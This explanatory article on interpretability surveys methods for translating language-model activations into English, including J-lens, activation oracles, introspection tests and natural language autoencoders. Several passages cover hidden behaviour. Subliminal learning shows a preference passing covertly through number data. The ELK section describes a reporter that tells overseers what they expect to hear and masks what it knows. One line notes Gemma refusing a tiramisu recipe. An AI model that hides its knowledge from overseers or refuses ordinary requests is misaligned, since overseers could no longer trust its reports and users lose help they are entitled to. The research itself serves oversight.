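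The method depends on the pattern being irregular. The three earlier directions for cats, cars and taxes were 120 degrees apart, so turning them by 120 degrees gives the same pattern with cats in the place of cars. Comparing shapes could not detect that mistake, so several incompatible translations would fit equally well. Real embeddings are much less symmetrical, but the method needs enough of them to reveal the irregularities. Adversarial training is also often unstable.

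Embedding models are more likely than most networks to represent texts in similar ways, because their designers train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. The activations in the middle of a language model also contain temporary results, such as the number of characters in a line or a half-finished sum. Success in translating finished embeddings between models is therefore only indirect evidence that the same method could translate these activations.

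### A preference hidden in numbers

Some information passes between models only when their weights are already closely related. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

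The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B. But the preference passed mainly between models with the same starting weights, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden message about cats that any capable model could understand.

One plausible explanation is that overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose the direction for cats in the teacher happens to make the number 782 slightly more likely. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental connection, so learning to write 782 more often can also strengthen its preference for cats. In a model with different starting weights, the direction for cats might make 415 more likely instead, so the same training data would strengthen some other preference or have no consistent effect.

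Vec2vec and subliminal learning therefore involve different kinds of similarity between models. Vec2vec can work between models with unrelated weights because it relies on relations between meanings, which both models learned from similar text. Subliminal learning seems to rely on accidental details of one set of weights. A translator that captured only what all models share would miss these details, which can influence what a model does.

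Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether this explains the effect in the GPT models.

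## What counts as a correct translation

If a program turns an activation into an English sentence, we need a standard for judging whether the sentence is right. Philosophers first worked on this problem for human languages, and AI researchers have since proposed their own standards. These standards can give different results even in simple cases.

We can compare possible translations of a single activation. A model reads "The capital of France is", and we save its activation for "is" halfway through the layers. When we replace this activation with the matching one from a sentence about Italy, the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". The original activation could be translated as "France", "Paris", "a European country" or "The capital of France is Paris".

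### Describing and translating

A forecaster can put a weather map into English: "Rain will reach Brittany this evening, but the south will stay dry." The map has shaded areas and lines of equal pressure but no verbs or conjunctions, so the forecaster supplies the grammar. Another forecaster could start with the pressure over the Atlantic and describe the same map equally well.

In the strict sense, a translation has the same meaning as the original and builds that meaning from corresponding parts. "Il ne pleut pas à Brest" contains a negation, a verb and a place, so an English translation such as "It is not raining in Brest" has to preserve all three. In a looser sense, any sentence with the same content counts as a translation, so "it is 21 degrees" can translate a thermometer reading.

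A language model trained to put activations into English will produce grammatical sentences whatever format the activations have, so readable output is no evidence that the activations form a language. Experiments that edit one constituent at a time, such as those by McCoy and colleagues, are much better evidence.

A true description can also miss the content altogether. "This activation comes from a sentence about geography" is true of our example, but it doesn't identify what the activation contributes to the answer.

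### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit the occasion just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, Quine accepted that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit" but insisted that this choice has no objective basis.

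Pointing to two parts of a rabbit and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one won't show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because the linguist must already have translated "same" to ask the question. A rival manual can translate that expression as "part of the same animal as" and predict the same answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that nothing can settle which object a speaker refers to. He meant that no fact makes one manual right and the other wrong, which is a stronger claim than that we can't find out which is right.

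We can write two manuals for our activation as well. In the first, the activation means "France" and the later layers find the capital. In the second, it means "Paris" and the later layers output that name. Both manuals predict that patching in the activation from the sentence about Italy will change the answer to "Rome".

Researchers have more evidence than Quine's linguist, who could only observe behaviour. They could patch the activation into "The main language of Japan is" and see whether the model answers "French". If it does, the second manual needs an extra step, from the city to the language people speak there. With enough extra steps, the manual can fit any answer, but each step is a claim about the model's computation, so researchers can look for that step in the later layers.

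No experiment could rule out some other rival translations. "France" and "all the regions of France taken together" apply to the same texts and have the same consequences. Similarly, changing the activations, as in the rotated models of the previous section, doesn't affect a model's behaviour if the weights applied to them change to match. But someone who reads either phrase about France will expect the same behaviour from the model, and for practical purposes, rival translations matter only if they lead to different expectations.

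### Charity towards a network

Donald Davidson in 1973 and David Lewis in 1974 tried to say how an interpreter should choose between rival readings. In Lewis's version, which Chalmers describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Both relied on the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should prefer the reading that makes the person most coherent and rational.

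Charity rules out some perverse manuals. If a manual swapped "France" and "Spain" throughout, our activation would mean "Spain", and the model would appear to believe that Paris is the capital of Spain and that the Eiffel Tower is there. The ordinary manual makes far more of the model's beliefs true.

We have some reason to expect this of people, because we share a world and a biology with them, and someone who was wrong about nearly everything would not survive for long. The justification for charity towards a network is less clear. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to expect at least that an AI system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is plausibly part of what having beliefs and desires means. He also accepts that the psychology of AI systems may differ from ours in ways that would make human principles misleading.

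Training provides a narrower justification. It rewards a model for predicting text, so we can expect a well-trained model to have information that helps it do this, including a good deal about France. But to predict what people who believe the Earth is flat will write, the model also needs to represent what they think. Training on prediction alone therefore gives us no reason to expect everything the model represents to form one coherent set of true beliefs.

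Interpreting a model charitably risks mistranslating it. For example, when Gemma's truth scores flipped for claims about chakras during a conversation, we could say that the model had acquired false beliefs, or that it correctly represented what its character would accept. If we interpret it charitably, we choose the second reading because it makes the model right. That reading may well be correct, but we would choose it even if it weren't.

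A translator must also be able to report mistakes. If a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", a charitable translator might decide the relevant direction means "largest city" and so hide the error. Charity is therefore safer for choosing between whole translation manuals than for translating a single activation.

### The same belief in a listener

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed a standard that can be calculated. They studied pairs of networks that learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors, which they called neuralese. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. The networks might have been sending the cars' exact coordinates or just signalling when they entered the intersection, and nobody could tell which from the vectors.

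Their idea was that two messages mean the same thing if they produce the same beliefs in a listener. Let x be the speaker's situation, c what the listener already knows, and z the message. The listener's belief is a probability for each possible situation:

β(z, c) = p(x | z, c)

The score for translating z as z′ is the average difference between the beliefs that the two messages produce, in the contexts where they are likely to occur:

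q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each situation, we take its probability p after the original message and its probability p′ after the translation, calculate p × log(p/p′), and add up the results. Identical beliefs give a score of zero, and the best translation has the lowest score.

Suppose the model's prompt is equally likely to be about the capital of France, Italy, Japan or Thailand. A listener who can read our activation is certain that the prompt is about France. The phrase "a European country" gives France and Italy a probability of 0.5 each, so its score is 1 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. "France" scores zero, and "an Asian country" has an infinite score because it rules out France.

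"Paris" also scores zero here, because anyone who hears it can infer that the prompt was about France. If the possible prompts also included "The mayor of Paris is", the two words would no longer produce the same belief. The score therefore depends on which situations we include. Phrases that apply in exactly the same situations get the same score whichever ones we include, as Quine would expect.

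Andreas and colleagues considered judging a message by what it makes the listener do, but rejected this for their purposes. In their example, a listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The speaker wants to describe a large hexagon, but the listener's language has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" is closer to the truth, but it also covers a small shape, so the listener might pull the wrong lever. "Few" covers only large shapes, so it guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a false belief about the number of sides. Similarly, translating our activation as "the city with the Eiffel Tower" would lead a reader to predict the right next word, even if the activation encodes the country and nothing about a city.

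They also proved that preserving beliefs limits how much worse the listener can do. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the score is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) on average. A score of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. The score of 0.69 for "a European country" gives a limit of about 1.18, which is no protection because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

The results were encouraging for simple games and modest for harder ones. In a colour-naming game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with human descriptions. In the driving game, the simulated listener had to choose which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57 per cent of the time with translated neuralese, compared with 77 per cent with messages from people. Random translations gave 50 per cent, and the phrases people most often used in the same situations gave 45 per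 cent.

Andreas and colleagues suggested that any network with an encoder and a decoder could be treated as a game of this kind. In a language model, the early layers would be the speaker and the later ones the listener, with the activations of the other tokens as context. The range of situations is harder to define than in a driving game, which has a limited number of them, because a language model may be processing any text.

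### Rebuilding the activation

A round trip can test a translation without a list of situations. One program turns an activation h into a text, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The text is good if the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. Natural language autoencoders, the subject of the next section, use this standard.

Testing a translation by having a second program reconstruct the activation from the text penalises vague translations. Suppose the activation is [2, 0] for France and [0, 2] for Italy, and both are equally common. If the text is only "a European country", the second program's best output is the midpoint, [1, 1], which gives a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. If the text is "France", the program can output [2, 0] and reduce the error to zero.

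But the two programs could also use a private code. If the first writes "teapot" for France and "umbrella" for Italy, and the second learns the same code, the error is zero but the text is useless to us. Cycle consistency had the same flaw when researchers translated embeddings between models.

An accurate text can also pass the reconstruction test for the wrong reason. If the text is just the model's input, such as "The capital of France is", the second program can reconstruct the activation exactly by running the original model on those words and saving the result. But the text only repeats the input, so it doesn't show what the model computed from it.

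One remedy for private codes is to rebuild the activation with a program that interprets text only as ordinary English. If "teapot" were code for something else, the program would still produce an activation about teapots, and the error would be large. The text then has to work for a listener outside the training, which brings the standard closer to that of Andreas and colleagues.

### Reporting what people would say

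We could instead train a translator on examples that people have checked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail in the cases where we need it. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. If such a plan lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, the predicted video will still show the diamond in place.

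To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply the right answers for simple plans, and the researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it is in the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would say. Both are right about every simple plan, but when the camera falsely shows the diamond in the vault, the translator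 answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, so they have the same error and the examples don't favour the translator. If the people who label the examples make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

Our activation is one of the easy cases. A direct translator reads the country from the activation and reports "France". A simulator recovers the prompt from the activation, predicts what a person would expect the model to represent, and also reports "France". To tell the two apart, we would need a case in which the model has information that the people checking the translation lack.

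One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state, since a simulator needs only the video and the plan. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing anything about it.

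This problem resembles Quine's, because two readings fit all the available evidence. But whether the diamond is in the vault is an ordinary fact, so one of the reporters is wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks will be messier than the cause-and-effect diagrams they use to describe the predictor, but they argue that a method that fails in a simple, possible case cannot be relied on in a complicated one.

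### When a translation is certain to exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one system's concepts must be expressible in terms of another's. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. Bob's latent may be quite different from Alice's.

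Imagine that two postcards arrive from the same country. Each names the country. The first also describes the weather and the second a meal, and these details are unrelated. If Alice's latent is the country, it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, neither postcard tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either postcard is enough to work out the latent. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

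Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions natural. Bob's latent must also mediate between the cards, but it doesn't have to be redundant. It might include both the country and the weather on the first card. Alice's latent is then a function of his, because we can get it by ignoring the weather. If Alice's latent included the meal as well as the country, it would still mediate between the cards, but we couldn't work out the meal from Bob's.

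The general proof follows the same pattern. Both observables contain the information in a redundant latent, and Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use the whole first postcard as his latent, or the whole second one. Alice can be certain of a translation in both cases only if each card alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition. So if both latents mediate, Alice has this guarantee only when hers is a natural latent.

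The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results usually agree. On average, knowing the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

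If a model had read the two postcards before answering our question about the capital, its variable for the country would be natural, and anyone with a suitable latent of their own could work out "France" from it. We can't divide "The capital of France is" into two parts that each reveal the country, so those words alone give no such guarantee.

A latent can fail the conditions and still be easy to translate. For example, neither half of a line of text determines the whole line's character count, but "42 characters" is a good translation of that count. Alice's guarantee has to cover every latent Bob might use, whereas a translator into English deals with one particular audience.

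The assumptions are also hard to meet. People and language models do not make the same predictions about text, and a human concept may not account for everything that two observations share. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that some function exists. That function could be very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments with flexible maps showed that such a function may explain very little. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

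### Concepts, claims and goals

"France" and "Paris" may both be correct translations of parts of our activation and still leave out how the model is using them. In Chalmers's example, a list of active concepts might include killing and people but would not show whether the system was representing an instruction to kill them or to spare them. He therefore wants translations to consist of propositions, which can be true or false, together with the system's attitude to each one. A system might believe a proposition, have it as a goal, give it a probability or suppose it for the sake of argument.

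In our example, the model might judge that Paris is the capital of France, or it might only be preparing to write "Paris" because a character in a story would say it. Chalmers distinguishes active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. We could therefore learn about a model's active judgements from an activation without establishing its standing beliefs.

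His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning and the judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a particular queen move will win. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it.

Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders list concepts without showing how they combine. Propositional probes can combine a name and a country into a statement, but only for kinds of statements that researchers chose in advance. Neither method clearly distinguishes a belief from a goal.

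Chalmers, like Geiger and colleagues, decides what a state represents by looking at the information it carries and how the system uses it. He says many philosophical theories of mental content use one or both of these criteria. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use is often compatible with several interpretations.

None of this requires a language of thought. Chalmers's account covers map-like states and even a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. An entry in a thought log can therefore be correct even when nothing in the system is structured like the sentence that reports it.

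### Concepts without an English word

Every standard so far becomes harder to apply if a network has concepts that people lack. The clearest case is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for vectors in its activations that encoded concepts new to people but teachable. They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

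The researchers used example positions instead of inventing words, in effect skipping the translation and letting the grandmasters form the concept themselves. This shows that people can learn a concept that has no name, at least if they already know a great deal about the subject. The search deliberately favoured teachable concepts, so we can't use it to estimate how many concepts can't be taught.

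Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a chess-playing transformer of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 50–65 per cent in deeper layers. This suggests that unfamiliar concepts may be more common in the deeper layers, though those layers may instead hold the human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

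Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should invent words for such concepts. They partly accept the objection that English can already describe anything if the description is long enough, but reply that a long description is hard to use in further sentences. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and could not form the word "houseboat".

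A new word can also keep us from assuming that a model's concept matches ours. If a neuron responds to positive film reviews and we label it "sentiment", we are likely to think it matches our own idea of sentiment, when it may not. The label "France" in our example could mislead us in the same way if the model's concept also covered things that we merely associate with the country.

Hewitt and colleagues added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Gemma wrote several answers to each of many instructions and scored them, and the researchers trained the vector to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The word therefore stood for whatever Gemma scored as a good answer. Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for one that was "extremely"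 good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. In the second case, Gemma sometimes refused a request for a tiramisu recipe.

The word could be combined with "extremely" and "not", even though its training included no negated examples, which is some evidence that it worked like an ordinary word. But the difference in scores is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The researchers could also use the word without knowing what it meant, and had to read the answers to find out that Gemma's concept of quality included effusive language.

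One could try asking the model for a definition. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the model in ways people would not expect from their ordinary meaning. A reader who found "lack" in a translated activation would probably never guess that it meant "in one sentence".

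## How activations are turned into English

Some tools translate an activation into a list of single words, while others write several paragraphs about it. A longer text can describe relations that a list leaves out, but it can also add more that the activation doesn't contain.

### Words the model is ready to say

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where activations have a different form from the ones the model's output step takes as input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, corrects for the difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces, immediately and later in the text.

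Suppose we nudge an activation slightly and let the remaining layers run. The last-layer activations for this token and all later ones will shift a little. The Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a last-layer activation moves for a small change in each number of the original activation. The researchers average these tables over many pairs of tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

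Here t is the position of the token we nudge, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J and applies the normal output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the result, the table W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left every activation unchanged, the method would be the logit lens.

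Averaging over texts separates what a direction generally makes the model say from what it does in one sentence. Suppose pushing an activation along some direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 and of "spider" by 1 in a question about legs. In each of two other texts, the same push raises the score of "spider" by 4 and leaves "eight" unchanged. Across the three texts, the average increase is 3 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens translates the direction as "spider", even in the question about legs, where it mostly promotes "eight".

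The lens can pick up words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" at some of the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. Its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it showed the next word of the output.

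### A tenth of the activation

The J-lens assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the activations, so some mixture of them could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore consider only mixtures of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space. The best such mixture never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, so the J-lens describes only a small part of what they contain.

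To test whether the model uses this part, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation is [3, 1, 5] and the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0], the exchange gives [1, 3, 5] and leaves the third number unchanged. After the exchange, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

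Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken word produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the answer. The timing makes it less likely that the vector for "spider" already contains some "eight" and that the swap just inserts some "six".

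A concept also has a large component outside the J-space, so the researchers tested whether swapping that component would change the model's answers just as effectively. They represented each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply it in different ways, and split the average into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside worked on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they held the part inside fixed. Most of the effect of the larger part therefore seems to come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

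The vectors also work to some extent as reusable words. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent in the expected way. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

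Another experiment suggests that some concepts are discrete, like words, rather than points on a continuous scale. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the starting vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to what one country or the other would have produced, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

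### What the word list misses

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison matters for translation mainly because much of the processing happens outside the workspace.

In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also encode the language in a form that the swap doesn't change.

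The number of characters in a line was even harder to find. When the model only had to continue a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. This fits earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku placed line breaks using positions on a curve. A word list would miss that computation unless someone asked the model how long the line was.

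The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 failed nearly all the two-step questions but did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

Anthropic summarises the result by saying that speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts do not involve the J-space. The claim about facts needs some qualification, because removing the J-space directions lowered Sonnet 4.5's score well below Haiku 4.5's on TriviaQA, a quiz without multiple-choice answers.

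Even within the J-space, the basic lens can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. Like a list of dictionary features, it doesn't show how those concepts combine.

### Putting questions to an activation

Researchers can get a whole statement from activations by training a language model to take them as input and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues introduced this task, called LatentQA, in 2024. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained more general models of this kind and tested them on material very different from the training data.

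An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h. For example, if v is [3, 4], which has length 5, and h has length 10, the added vector is [6, 8]. Activations of very different sizes can then go through the same procedure.

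The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle used activations from a conversation to answer questions about its hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes/no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones that produced the activations. These prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from ordinary text.

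An oracle could answer many such questions by recovering the original text from the activations and reading it. To test whether oracles can do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues asked them about information that wasn't in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to say, for example, what Maria's favourite food was. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent in the open models, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

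Another test used an earlier study's models, which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so they had learned something more general than their training tasks.

These success rates mean most answers to these questions were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles don't learn to express uncertainty and often answer even when they have little information. Some of the failures may come from the models being read. The models that had learned invented biographies answered over 80 per cent of open questions about them correctly but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so their activations may not have held the facts in a very usable form.

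Training on known answers also raises the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. An oracle can do as well in training by working out what a person would say as by reading the activation. The secret words are evidence against the simplest version of this problem, because a person who saw only the prompt couldn't have guessed them.

### Asking the model itself

We could also ask a model what is in its own activations, without using an extra reader. But the model was trained on many human descriptions of thinking and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether the model could report them.

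To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey saved the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. Without this rule, a model that the vector had only made more likely to write "dust" could write the word and then infer from its own text that something was wrong.

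Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated yes/no questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its success. In 50 trials, Lindsey also asked the model to name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, so that it could mention the injected word either way. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of them.

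Success depended heavily on the setup. A weak injection often went unnoticed, and a strong one could take over the answer. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, reported detecting a concept no more often when one had been injected than when none had.

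The J-lens experiments suggest that a model can report a concept mainly when the concept lies in the J-space. In a variation on Lindsey's test, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. It named the injected concept in most trials when they used a J-lens vector, but rarely when they used the component of the concept outside the J-space. Self-report may therefore be limited to much the same material as the word list, and it is currently a far less reliable way to read that material.

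### A description that can rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in text without needing a question or a set of correct answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a text z. The activation reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. It consists of the model's layers up to the one h came from, followed by a simple learned conversion.

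Both learn from the same average error:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error of a program that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

This is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It is 0 for a program that always outputs the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. In our earlier example, France was [2, 0] and Italy was [0, 2], so the average is [1, 1], and a program that always outputs it has an error of 2. If the reconstructor uses the text to output [1.5, 0.5] for France and [0.5, 1.5] for Italy, the error is 0.5 and the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

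The reconstructor is trained with ordinary supervised learning to predict an activation from a text. The verbalizer is harder to train because it chooses one token at a time, and a chosen token can't be adjusted slightly to make it better. The researchers therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

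### Why the text is readable at all

The loss doesn't require the text to be English, so the two programs can develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both programs on example analyses. They cut texts off at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a short analysis of each one, including what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stops. The verbalizer learns to produce this analysis from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. This training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a further penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from how it wrote at the start. The autoencoders they evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

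Opus 4.5 never sees the activations, so the warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what a reader of the text would expect to find in them. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The later rise in FVE shows that the descriptions gained information about the activations, but some of that information could be extra detail about the input. The descriptions sometimes quote the input directly, though they can't always reproduce all of it, because they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts could be longer.

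A high FVE also doesn't guarantee that a description includes what most affects the model's behaviour. The J-space holds at most a tenth of the variance in an activation, yet it accounted for most of the effect on two-step questions. A description with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, so it could miss the entire J-space. The two results come from different experiments, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason to test descriptions by intervening on the model as well.

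### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results:

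Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They rescaled this difference and added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose the reconstructor turns the original description into [4, 1] and the edited one into [1, 5]. The difference is [−3, 4], which has length 5. If the real activation is [6, 8], which has length 10, and α is 0.5, the vector we add should have length 0.5 × 10 = 5. The difference already has that length, so we add it unchanged and get [3, 12]. Because we use only the difference, errors the reconstructor makes on both texts cancel out.

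The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. In one success, the hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, such as one that mentioned a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer that earlier work had linked to planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

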